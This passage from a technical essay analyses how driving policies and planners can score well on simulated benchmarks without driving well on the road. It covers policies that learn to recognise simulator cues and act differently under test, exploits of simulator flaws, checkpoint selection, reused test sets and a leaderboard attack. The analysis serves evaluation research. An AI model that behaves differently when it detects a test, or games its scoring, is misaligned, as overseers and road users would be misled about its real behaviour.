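The first term is the reward from simulated driving. The second, weighted by λ, is larger when the policy assigns a high probability to what human drivers did in the recordings D. If reward and imitation favor different actions in the same traffic, a policy that can distinguish simulated from recorded inputs can satisfy both terms better than one that can't.

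The cue-value formula applies if we approximate each term by a squared error around its best action. With g_S as the best gap for the reward and g_R as the human gap, the policy minimizes (g − g_S)² + λ(g − g_R)². Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into the earlier loss, with q = 1/(1 + λ). The cue is then worth

$$q(1-q)\Delta^2=\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

The incentive to distinguish the simulator from the road is strongest when the developer weights reward and imitation equally (λ = 1).

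Lu and colleagues made eight reward updates for every imitation update and used half the learning rate for imitation. If the two kinds of update otherwise had equal effects, λ would be 1/16 and q(1−q) would be about 0.055, roughly a fifth of its maximum. The actual balance also depends on the size of the gradients, so this is only a rough guide.

The size of the conflict, Δ, depends on the maneuver. Their reward penalizes the car for coming within 1 meter of another vehicle or of the road edge. Ordinary following gaps are much longer than that, so the penalty doesn't apply and the policy can copy people. But if people leave only 0.6 meters when they pass parked cars on a narrow street, Δ is 0.4. The best policy without a cue leaves about 0.98 meters everywhere. A policy with a perfect cue could leave 1.0 meters in the simulator and 0.6 on the road, and a simulated test would then overstate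 how much room it leaves on the road. The gain from using the cue is only 0.055 × 0.4², or about 0.009, so training might never produce this behavior.

The policy also has to be able to detect the simulator, and Lu and colleagues gave it few cues for doing so. It receives a list of vehicle positions and speeds, road geometry, traffic lights and the route, but no images that could contain rendering flaws. The simulated drives also begin from the same kind of recordings that supply the human examples.

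Object-level inputs still contain cues that distinguish the simulator from real driving, because things move differently in it. The simulated car follows a simplified physics model exactly, which a real car doesn't. Replayed drivers don't react to the policy, whereas the drivers in the original recordings could react to the human at the wheel. These cues take time to build up, and each training segment lasted only 10 seconds. Removing images therefore greatly weakens the incentive but doesn't eliminate it. Lu and colleagues did not test whether their policy used these cues.

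They expected the policy to behave differently in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Imitation should dominate where the recordings offer many examples, and reward should dominate where they offer few. This is not evaluation-conditional behavior, because the policy is responding to a change in the driving situation and should switch in the same way on the road.

In the hardest 1% of test scenarios, the combined policy crashed or left the road in 2.59% of drives, compared with 4.21% for the best imitation policy trained on the same data and 4.33% for the policy trained on reward alone. But across all scenarios, it failed slightly more often than that imitation policy (2.81% against 2.45%) and covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did. Both training and testing used replayed traffic. The results show that reward helped in difficult simulated situations, but not whether the policy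 would pass a parked car the same way on a real street.

Developers can avoid the conflict between the two standards by applying both to the same samples. *SPACeR* does this inside the simulator by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behavior during self-play, so the policy doesn't have to match a separate set of real recordings.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, do it on real recordings. For each candidate path they combine its similarity to the human path with its PDMS, the NAVSIM score, into one target probability:

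$$p(a_i)\propto \mathrm{Sim}(a_i)^{w_1}\times \mathrm{PDMS}(a_i)^{w_2}$$

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. Take the two following gaps from the NAVSIM example, with a PDMS of 0.563 for the short gap and 0.917 for the long one. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.4 and both weights are 1, the products are 0.338 and 0.367, and the target is a 48% chance of the short gap and 52% of the long one. The policy has to make this compromise on every frame. A cue that marked some frames as tests would not help it, since the target doesn't depend on where the frame came from. *SimScale*, by contrast, applies the imitation loss only to real images.

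### Scenario rewards and several simulators

Training entirely in simulation can also reward a policy for recognizing a test if the scoring rules differ between scenarios. Suppose an engineer penalizes any gap below 2.5 seconds in emergency-braking scenarios but favors a gap of 1.8 seconds in ordinary driving. If the emergency scenarios always take place in one simulated town, the policy can learn to keep the longer gap there before any emergency begins. With emergencies in 20% of the training, using the town to choose the gap reduces the average squared error in the gap by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7² = 0.078. If the developer then runs its release tests in that town, the car will look more cautious than it is elsewhere.

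There are good reasons for rewards to vary. Knox and colleagues point out that values and driving culture differ between regions, and suggest that a policy's input could include such context. Self-play developers also use reward conditioning, in which the policy receives the current reward settings as an input and adjusts its driving style to match. Engineers can see an explicit setting and fix it at the same value for tests and for the road, but problems arise when the policy has to infer the reward rule from the town it is driving in.

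Training across several simulators can have a similar effect even with one scoring rule. With any number of simulators, the value of knowing which one is running is

$$\sum_k q_k\,(g_k-\bar g)^2$$

where q_k is the share of training in simulator k, g_k is the best gap there and ḡ is the weighted average of the best gaps. This is their variance, and with two simulators it reduces to q(1−q)Δ². If three equally common simulators favor gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, it comes to 0.167.

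If the best gaps differ because one simulator has weaker brakes, recognizing the simulator is domain adaptation. But if one simulator has a flaw like wall-sliding, the policy earns more reward by exploiting it there and driving properly in the others. A test in the flawed simulator would then trigger behavior that the policy might never show on the road. Developers can prevent this by varying the flaw at random within every simulator, without changing anything else the policy can see. The policy then can't know in advance whether the exploit will work, although a policy with memory may find out by trying it.

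### Fine-tuning on the NAVSIM score

Researchers train many recent planners with PDMS or its parts as the reward, then report the planners' PDMS. *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards using the extended score of NAVSIM v2, which adds rules such as those for traffic lights and lane keeping. The planner scored 62.6 when the reward was closeness to the human path, 87.8 when it was PDMS, and 88.6 when each sub-score had a separate reward.

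The jump from 62.6 to 87.8 overstates what the PDMS reward adds. The distance reward is a poor baseline because it produced extremely rough plans, which scored 3.9 out of 100 on extended comfort. In another comparison, the same planner scored 87.3 when it learned to predict distance and safety scores without reinforcement learning. Compared with that score, using PDMS as the reward added about half a point, and using the separate rewards added 1.3 points.

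Yao and colleagues also cut training from 64.4 to 13.6 hours by looking up rewards instead of simulating each plan. They scored 8,192 reference paths in advance and gave every plan the score of its nearest reference. A policy could exploit this, because a plan that clips a parked car can receive a full score if the nearest reference path just misses the car. The final benchmark simulates the actual plan, so it should reveal such errors, and the high scores for avoiding collisions and staying within road boundaries suggest they were rare.

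A version of the planner without lidar also did well in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that supplies none of these rewards. It completed 47.5% of the route on average, compared with 42.6% for the best earlier method. This is evidence that the planner works outside the benchmark it was trained on. But Yao and colleagues didn't test a version without the reward in HUGSIM, so the result doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement. HUGSIM's score also uses some of the same measures as the reward, including collisions and time to collision.

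Ma and colleagues, who sampled eight paths per scene, raised PDMS from 86.5 to 88.8 on NAVSIM's first version. They first used a separate network to change only the direction the car pointed at each position along the planned path, which added 1.1 points, nearly half of the gain. Better headings may make a path easier for the simulated controller to follow, and they change which corner of the car crosses a boundary. Some of the gain may also come from the imitation training that preceded the reward. So a higher PDMS doesn't necessarily mean that the planner chose a better path.

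In both cases, training and testing used the same kind of real camera frames. Any habit that raises PDMS, like the longer following gap in the NAVSIM example, should therefore carry over to other real frames, and the planner gains nothing by detecting a test.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved from NAVSIM to a closed-loop test. The researchers first trained a language-model-based planner by imitation on Bench2Drive data, then fine-tuned it with rewards derived from PDMS. One version used scores predicted by a separate reward model trained on real NAVSIM images. The others calculated PDMS by rule, and the last also rewarded the planner for following navigation commands and traffic law.

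| Training | Driving Score | Success Rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Predicted PDMS as reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Calculated PDMS as reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS, commands and law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The rise from 40.2 to 51.4 shows that a reward model trained on real images can give useful scores for CARLA's computer-generated images. It also shows that rewarding individual plans can improve closed-loop driving, which is a harder test than predicting the same score. Because both the fine-tuning and the test used CARLA, the result doesn't show that a policy trained in simulation works on the road.

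Comfort fell with every increase in the Driving Score, even though PDMS contains a comfort term. Chen and colleagues mention that this term is nearly always 1 on NAVSIM. If every sampled plan scores 1 for comfort, the term adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average, so the policy receives no signal to drive smoothly. PDMS also scores one four-second plan at a time. Each plan can be smooth by itself while the car jerks whenever it switches to a new one, which only a closed-loop test measures.

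## Choosing checkpoints by their simulation scores

Simulation scores can influence a policy even if no training step uses them. Suppose a training run saves 200 checkpoints and engineers release the one with the best simulation score. This selection doesn't change any checkpoint's weights, but it can make a behavior that is rare among saved checkpoints common among released ones if that behavior raises the score.

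Selection favors a habit only if the checkpoints differ in it and those that have it score higher. If some checkpoints keep a following gap of 1.6 seconds and others 2.4, and the scoring program penalizes short gaps, the winner will probably keep a longer gap than average. If all of them kept the same gap, the penalty would not affect the choice. Comfort scores on NAVSIM are nearly this uniform, with all eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared scoring at least 99.9 out of 100. For a habit to build up over several releases, later models must also inherit it from the chosen one.

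### The best of 200

If the 200 simulation scores follow a normal distribution, the best one is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Adding candidates raises the best score less and less, since the best of 2,000 would be only about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

The expected lead on the road also depends on ρ, the correlation between simulation scores and road performance:

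$$\mathbb{E}[\text{road lead}]=\rho\times 2.75$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the checkpoint with the best simulation score has an expected lead on the road of about 1.37 standard deviations, half its lead in the simulator. Choosing it is still worthwhile, but it has about a 6% chance of driving worse on the road than the average checkpoint.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Kadian and colleagues tested indoor robots and found a correlation for success rate of 0.18 with wall-sliding and 0.844 without it, which would give expected leads of 0.5 and 2.3. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but neither benchmark measures road driving. Their figure also compares planners with different architectures, whereas checkpoints from one training run all share an architecture. They warn that the relationship within one architecture could be stronger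 or weaker.

Luck also affects which checkpoint scores highest. Wang and colleagues report that Bench2Drive's Driving Score varies by about 5 points when the same model runs with different random seeds. If 5 points is the standard deviation of this noise, and the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of only 2, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²) = 5.4. The best of 200 checkpoints would then appear to be 14.8 points above average, but only 4/29 of that lead, or about 2 points, would be real. Engineers can remove most of this error by rerunning the leading candidates with new seeds.

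Choosing one of 200 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits of information from the test to the released model. That is far too little to specify a network's weights, so everything the chosen checkpoint can do must come from its training.

### A rare checkpoint that recognizes the simulator

Suppose 1% of the checkpoints keep a longer gap only when the images look rendered, and this raises their simulation score by one standard deviation. Such checkpoints could exist without any reward for the difference, because training in a simulator can leave part of a learned habit dependent on the cue. If the winner's score is x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has the trait:

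$$P=\frac{f\,e^{x-1/2}}{f\,e^{x-1/2}+1-f}$$

Here f is the share of checkpoints with the trait, and a checkpoint with the trait is e^(x−1/2) times as likely to score x as one without it. With f = 0.01 and x = 2.75, that ratio is 9.5 and P is about 9%.

The checkpoint with the highest score is almost nine times as likely to have the trait as one chosen at random, but it probably still doesn't have it, because only about two of the 200 checkpoints do. Even with the advantage the trait gives, the better of those two scores 1.56 on average, while the best of the other 198 scores about 2.74.

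Selection also can't create the trait. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 checkpoints has it, in which case no scoring rule can pick one that does. Gradient descent, by contrast, can strengthen even a very weak response to a useful cue.

If a checkpoint with the trait wins with a score of 2.75, one standard deviation of its lead exists only in the simulator. Its expected lead on the road is therefore 0.5 × 1.75, or about 0.87, instead of 1.37.

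On its own, the score rewards a long gap equally whether a checkpoint keeps it everywhere or only in the simulator. A second filter can favor the checkpoints that keep it only in the simulator. Suppose another 10% of checkpoints keep the long gap everywhere, with the same gain in the simulator. A winner with a score of 2.75 then has a 49% chance of keeping the long gap everywhere and a 5% chance of recognizing the simulator and keeping it only there. If test drivers first reject every car whose gap on the road annoys them, they remove the checkpoints that always keep a long gap, and the chance that the winner recognizes the simulator rises to about 10%.

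In this example, the road test doubles the chance of releasing a policy that recognizes tests, because the simulator and the test drivers apply opposite standards to the same habit. Ofria's digital organisms faced a similar conflict.

### What the next model inherits

If a team chooses a checkpoint once and then trains its next policy from fresh random weights on the same recordings, the trait will again appear in 1% of checkpoints, so the choice affects only one release.

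The result is different if the team continues training from the winner. Suppose every round produces 200 new checkpoints. If the last winner had the trait, all of them keep it, and if not, 1% of them acquire it. After R rounds, the chance that the current model has the trait is

$$1-(1-0.0875)^R$$

The chance is 37% after five rounds and 60% after ten. If the team picked a checkpoint at random each time, it would be 10% after ten rounds.

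Selection can restore the trait even if retraining partly removes it. If only half of the new checkpoints keep the trait, the best of them will score around 3.5, and the next winner will have the trait with a probability of about 95%.

Repeated rounds of selection can also build a trait that no checkpoint had at the start. Let b be the difference between a policy's gap in the simulator and its gap on the road, and suppose b correlates at only 0.1 with the simulation score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 200 checkpoints then raises b by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. If each new set of checkpoints varies around the previous winner's b as widely as the first set varied, ten rounds raise b by about 2.7 standard deviations. Only about 3 in 1,000 of the original checkpoints would have a b that large. But if retraining removes half of the accumulated change in each round, b levels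 off at about 0.55 standard deviations. Training on data that directly penalizes the difference would remove more.

Adding training data after failed tests is a third way for scores to influence later models, and it can carry much more information than choosing a checkpoint. A list of passes and failures on Bench2Drive's 220 routes can carry up to 220 bits, compared with 7.6 for a choice among 200 checkpoints. Added data can also teach a specific maneuver directly, while selection can only act on useful variations that have already appeared.

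Ma and colleagues automated a version of this in CARE-Drive, the planner whose headings and positions they refined separately. Before every imitation epoch except the first, they had the previous version of the planner plan a path for each training scene that the scoring program could handle. If that path scored more than one PDMS point below the human path, the scene counted twice as much in that epoch. This raised the test score from 85.9 to 86.5. The scores used to set the weights came from training scenes, but were calculated with the same formula as the test score.

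### A documented family of driving models

CARE-Drive also shows how test results can influence later models through the training recipe. Ma and colleagues trained the final system in eight stages and kept the last checkpoint of each stage rather than picking the best-scoring epoch. However, they report consulting results on a small test set when they chose a position module for an earlier system and explored variants of its heading module. The later systems "inherit those recipe choices", although the team fixed these systems' final weights before the full test.

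Their results also show how unreliable a small set of scenes can be for choosing between similar models. They compared the final recipe with two variants that added safety penalties.

| Variant | PDMS on 497 validation scenes | PDMS on 12,146 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 90.675 | 88.837 |
| Penalty while training positions | 90.819 | 88.682 |
| Penalty while training headings | 90.949 | 88.655 |

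The order on the test scenes is the reverse of the order on the validation scenes. The differences are small, and both confidence intervals for the test differences include zero after adjustment for two comparisons. So the validation scores did not identify a better model, though a selection script using them would have had a clear winner.

Similarly, the last training stage lowered the validation score from 91.04 to 90.68 but raised the test score from 88.67 to 88.84. A script that kept only the checkpoint with the best validation score would have discarded the checkpoint from this stage.

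In another experiment, Ma and colleagues decided in advance to train seven more stages only if a new base network scored at least 87.611 on the validation scenes and had a lower safety cost than the existing one. It scored 87.534 and had the same safety cost, so they stopped. Setting the rule in advance prevented them from looking for a favorable comparison afterwards, but small differences on 497 scenes can still determine which models are trained further.

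### What the theory of reused test sets predicts

A score becomes less trustworthy when developers use it to choose a model and then report it as that model's performance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a simple limit on the damage. Suppose that, for any one candidate fixed in advance, the test gives a misleading result with a probability of at most β. If developers use the test to choose among N candidates, the probability that the result for the chosen one is misleading is at most

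$$P(\text{misleading})\leq N\beta$$

Each extra bit of choice doubles the limit. Suppose a benchmark has 220 independent pass-or-fail routes drawn at random from a population. For one policy fixed in advance, the chance that the measured success rate exceeds the true rate by more than 8.3 percentage points is at most 5%. For the best of 200 policies, the margin for the same 5% chance grows to 13.7 points. After ten rounds with 200 candidates each, it is 36 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to Bench2Drive, because its routes are not a random sample.

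These are worst-case limits, but Dwork and colleagues also showed that severe overfitting can happen. They generated 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst used a held-out dataset to check which features seemed to predict the labels, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data. The analyst had checked thousands of features against that data, which can reveal far more about it than one choice among 200 checkpoints.

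Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions in which participants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores. They describe an attack that needs no skill at the task. A participant submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote adds up each set's small advantage on the hidden test cases. With k submissions and n test cases, the final score can overstate true performance by an amount that grows as √(k/n).

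Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Its worst-case error grows as the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions. Going from 200 to 20,000 submissions multiplies the error from the attack by 10, but the bound on the Ladder's error by only about 1.2. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may also explain why overfitting is often mild in practice, since researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder.

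### Why rankings often survive

Later evidence mostly supports this more optimistic view. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

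The newer models' lead grew on the new images, though it should have shrunk if it had come from overfitting. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to slightly harder images. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), public rankings in competitions on the website Kaggle were also a good guide to rankings on private data.

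Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks to test the effect of selection directly. In each run they chose the best of 30 training configurations twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same configuration almost half the time. The ranking of model types hardly changed as long as they tuned every type the same way.

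One possible reason is that successful training recipes are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told AI research agents only whether each model beat the best one so far. Across eight datasets, these agents generally did as well as agents that saw full scores. In a separate test, new agents could largely reproduce the best results from descriptions of 32 tokens, or word fragments. Bertran and colleagues then told agents with access to the validation data to maximize the validation score by any means. These agents overfit, and their extra gains disappeared when new agents rebuilt the models from short descriptions.

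But a recipe that trains a policy to recognize tests could be just as short. "Imitate people on real images and penalize gaps below 2.5 seconds on rendered ones" would fit in 32 tokens, and an agent that followed it could reproduce both the high simulation score and the different behavior on the road. A short description makes it unlikely that the policy has memorized individual test cases, but doesn't rule out that it has learned to drive differently on simulated images in general.

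There is also reason to doubt that results for single scores apply to driving. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the Ladder's protection can fail when a benchmark has many criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best by some weighting. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the feedback reported only new best overall scores, the attacking model finished first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of trials. When the feedback revealed the separate scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, this happened in an average of 95.2% of trials.

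Driving benchmarks often report collisions, progress, comfort and other measures separately, so their users get the richer kind of feedback. However, Allouah and Duchi studied deliberate attacks and leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

### What a new simulated test can detect

Recht and colleagues separate the possible reasons for a difference between an old test and a new one:

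$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its error rates on the populations those sets come from. The "adaptivity gap", L_S − L_D, measures how much developers have tuned the model to the old test cases. The "distribution gap", L_D − L_D′, comes from differences between the two populations. The rest of the difference between L_S and L_S′ is the new test's sampling error, L_D′ − L_S′.

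In driving, D could be every drive that a simulator can produce, and D′ could be driving on real roads. Suite overfitting to a fixed list of simulated routes is part of the adaptivity gap, so developers can detect it by generating new routes in the same simulator. A policy that recognizes rendered images will do equally well on the new routes, so its advantage is part of the distribution gap, as are the effects of inaccurately simulated brakes and unrealistic traffic. The theory of reused test sets covers only the adaptivity gap, so neither the Ladder nor a secret set of simulated routes protects against a policy that recognizes the simulator.

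Stable rankings don't rule this out either. Once every candidate has inherited the same simulator-dependent habit, the habit raises all their simulation scores by the same amount and no longer affects which one is chosen. The scores could then rank the candidates correctly for the road while overstating how well they all drive there.

### Release decisions at driving companies

Selection has a much larger effect when a company ranks its candidates than when it only requires them to pass. Suppose a candidate passes if its simulation score is above the median, and engineers then choose among the passing candidates for unrelated reasons. The chosen model's expected lead in the simulator is 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 2.75 for the best of 200. The simulator-recognizing trait, which started in 1% of checkpoints, rises to 1.7% instead of 9%.

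Waymo's 2026 account of its development process doesn't give a rule for comparing candidates, so we can't tell whether the process is closer to choosing the best of 200 or to accepting any that reach a pass mark.

NVIDIA's public driving challenge is closer to choosing the entry with the best score, because it compares entries by how long they drive in simulation without an at-fault incident, but a challenge result is not a decision to release a car. Before the full release of its new model, comma tried it in nightly builds on real roads, which would expose problems that drivers notice. Drivers might not notice if the model left a slightly shorter gap on the road than in the simulator.

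A company that road-tests only the checkpoints that score best in simulation will also struggle to measure how well its simulator predicts performance on the road. If simulation scores and road performance have a correlation of 0.5 across all checkpoints, the correlation falls to about 0.33 among checkpoints that score above the median in simulation, because their scores vary less. Engineers could get a better estimate by also driving a random sample of the rejected checkpoints on a closed course and comparing each one's following gap there with its gap in a simulation of the same course.

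## High benchmark scores without test recognition

In 2023, planners with no view of the road matched the best camera-based planners on nuScenes, then the usual dataset for open-loop tests. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path, speed and similar data, but no camera images or laser scans. The network reduced the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path by about 20%.

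The past path was a questionable input because a human driver had produced it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path and kept only the speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. They compared the resulting network with camera-based planners such as UniAD and introduced a measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

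| Planner | Average distance error | Plans with a collision | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The blind network has a lower distance error than both versions of UniAD, but it does worse than both on the new measure because a planner has to see where a road bends to stay on it.

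The blind network does well because most of nuScenes is straight driving, and the car's own speed is very informative even in traffic. A driver following another car has usually matched its speed already, so a planner that continues at that speed keeps a reasonable gap without detecting the other car.

Camera-based planners also learned to rely on this information. When Li and colleagues gave a planner called VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 meters per second, its plans became highly impractical. None of this involves recognizing a test, because a planner without usable images would drive the same way on the road and hit a vehicle that stopped in front of it.

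Later benchmarks made this shortcut much less effective. On NAVSIM, which filters out the easiest scenes and scores plans by rules instead of distance, a network given only motion data and the command scores 66.4, compared with 83.4 for UniAD. On Bench2Drive, the network from Zhai and colleagues completed no routes without an infraction.

In harder scenes, distance error can again indicate how well a planner drives. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied traffic, and the network without cameras had both the largest distance error and the worst closed-loop driving, with a success rate of 1%.

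### Driving from memory

These results show that a planner needs more input than its own speed, but not that it needs a view of the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether it does by replacing a planner's view of the road with views from earlier drives at the same place.

Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, a planner built by Kirby and colleagues. Its image-processing layers compress images from four cameras into a small set of features. Löwens and colleagues ran these layers on the training drives and stored the features with the car's position and heading. During the test, the planner received no images. It retrieved the stored features of up to ten views recorded within 20 meters, each from a different drive, along with where each was recorded relative to the car. After some further training on this input, the rest of the planner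 worked as before.

The stored views can show lanes, crosswalks and perhaps that a street is usually busy, but not which vehicles are there now, because most of the views come from drives several weeks earlier or later.

The table compares three versions of the planner: one with its cameras, one with memory instead, and one with neither. All three also receive the car's own motion and the navigation command. RealEngine and HUGSIM are photorealistic simulators.

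| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, PDMS | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, extended score | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, Success Rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
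| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, removing the cameras lowers the score by 20.8 points, and memory restores 18.2 of them, or 88%. On the second version, memory restores 91% of the lost points. A single stored view was enough to score 89.8 on the first version, while replacing the memories with a detailed map gave 86.6.

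Even in the 5,409 NAVSIM scenes with a vehicle ahead, where other traffic might be expected to make memory fail, the planner with memory scored only 2.7 points lower than the one with cameras. In the 135 scenes with a merging vehicle, it scored slightly higher.

Memory restores much less on Bench2Drive, recovering 47% of the lost Driving Score and 25% of the lost Success Rate. The planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five on which a vehicle joins the highway ahead, where slowing down before every merge was enough. It did badly where it had to react to something unpredictable. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its Driving Score was 28.2, compared with 64.5 with cameras. Even these results somewhat overstate the planner's ability, because it often stayed still until Löwens and colleagues made it select plans by predicted progress alone, which raised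 its score from 26.6 to 34.7.

RealEngine shows that scores depend heavily on how the planner is tested. In open loop, on 14 scenes from NAVSIM, the planner scored as well with memory as with cameras. When the simulator carried out the plans over the same short period, the score with memory fell by 15 points, while the score with cameras rose slightly. Löwens and colleagues attribute this mainly to the speed input. The first plan starts from the speed a human driver chose while looking at the traffic, but later plans start from the speed the planner itself produced.

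In tests with added road users, the planner did worse with memory than with neither input. Perhaps it drove on because its memory showed a clear road, while the version without memory made little progress and so met less traffic. RealEngine has only 21 tests of this kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A long closed-loop test isn't necessarily harder to pass from memory. The planner's drives in HUGSIM lasted up to 56 seconds, yet driving from memory lowered its score by only 4.2 points. The 87 scenarios come from 12 routes, most of them straight. A test can reveal that a planner ignores traffic only if the traffic does something a careful driver couldn't predict from the location alone.

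The audit measures what a score requires, not how camera-based planners drive. DrivoR does far better with its cameras than without them on Bench2Drive and when road users are added, so it does use the camera input. An ordinary NAVSIM entrant also couldn't have used memory this way, because the benchmark doesn't supply the car's absolute position, which Löwens and colleagues had to add.

### Did the planner memorize the test locations?

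A planner can use a familiar place as a cue that it is being tested. In both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the training and test drives cover some of the same places, so a camera-based planner might have learned how to drive at particular junctions that appear in the test. Löwens and colleagues checked this by training DrivoR with camera input on data that excluded the test location.

For NAVSIM v2, the researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, leaving about 80% of it, and tested only in Pittsburgh. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. For Bench2Drive, they removed two of the simulated towns from the training data and tested only in those towns. The Driving Score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2, and the Success Rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

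If memorized places had produced most of the planner's score, removing them from training should have lowered it substantially. But the experiment covers only one planner, and a rise of 3.7 points after removing a fifth of the data suggests that scores also vary for other reasons, so the experiment could miss a small effect of memorization. It also can't detect the weakness that the memory planner exposed, because a planner in an unfamiliar city can still see the lanes and crosswalks and drive cautiously without reacting to anyone.

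### Why careful driving scores well over four seconds

The planner with memory drove more conservatively than the one with cameras, especially where traffic is often dense. The PDMS formula makes this a good strategy. If a car has no collision, stays on the road, keeps a safe time to collision and drives smoothly, its score depends only on its progress EP:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\frac{7+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

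A car with a progress of 0.9 scores 0.958, and a slower one with 0.8 scores 0.917, a loss of only 0.04. A collision with another road user would reduce the score to zero, so slowing down raises the average score if it prevents such a failure in more than 4.3% of scenes. In the actual results, the planner with memory scored 4.0 points lower on progress than the one with cameras, which accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.6 points between their total scores.

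The test is also too short to show the consequences of driving slowly. At 10 meters per second, a car that drives 10% too slowly is 4 meters behind after four seconds. After two minutes it is 120 meters behind and may have missed a green light. Wang and colleagues call this build-up of small deviations the snowball effect and suggest it as one reason NAVSIM and closed-loop results differ. They recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for driving too slowly.

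Bench2Drive's usual protocol also allows very slow driving, since it leaves speed out of the Driving Score. The routes that the memory planner completed without an infraction averaged 110 meters and 79 seconds. That is about 1.4 meters per second, or walking pace, including any stops.

The planner often stopped correctly at red lights and crosswalks that it couldn't see, which caution alone doesn't explain. In most of the cases that Löwens and colleagues examined, the human driver had begun to brake before the test started. The planner received the falling speed as an input, had a crosswalk ahead in memory, and kept braking. This is a weaker form of the shortcut that worked on nuScenes. On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so its initial motion gives the planner no clue about what to do next.

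### Planners trained on the benchmark's own sub-scores

Some NAVSIM planners use PDMS as a reward, while others, including DrivoR, choose between paths by their predicted sub-scores. DrivoR proposes 64 paths for each scene. During training, NAVSIM's scoring rules give each path its true sub-scores, and one part of the network, the scoring head, learns to predict them by minimizing

$$L_{\text{score}}=-\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\left[s_{ci}\ln\hat{s}_{ci}+(1-s_{ci})\ln(1-\hat{s}_{ci})\right]$$

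where s_ci is the true sub-score c of path i and ŝ_ci is the prediction. If a path causes a collision, its true sub-score is 0. Predicting 0.9 for it adds 2.3 to the loss, while predicting 0.1 adds only 0.1.

Kirby and colleagues prevent this loss from changing the part of the network that proposes paths, which learns from human driving. The formula therefore influences which path the planner chooses more than which paths it proposes. The planner scored 80.1 on validation scenes with one proposed path and 90.0 with 64, and doubling that number brought no further improvement. About ten points of the score thus depend on having several paths and choosing among them by predicted sub-scores.

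On the test scenes, DrivoR drove farther in four seconds than human drivers did in the same situations, with a progress score of 90.0 against their 87.5. This doesn't mean that it drove better. People may hold back because a parked van blocks their view or a child is standing near the curb, and the formula credits this caution only if it prevents a violation. DrivoR's total score was still lower than the human one (93.7 against 94.8) because it had more collisions and near misses and left the road more often.

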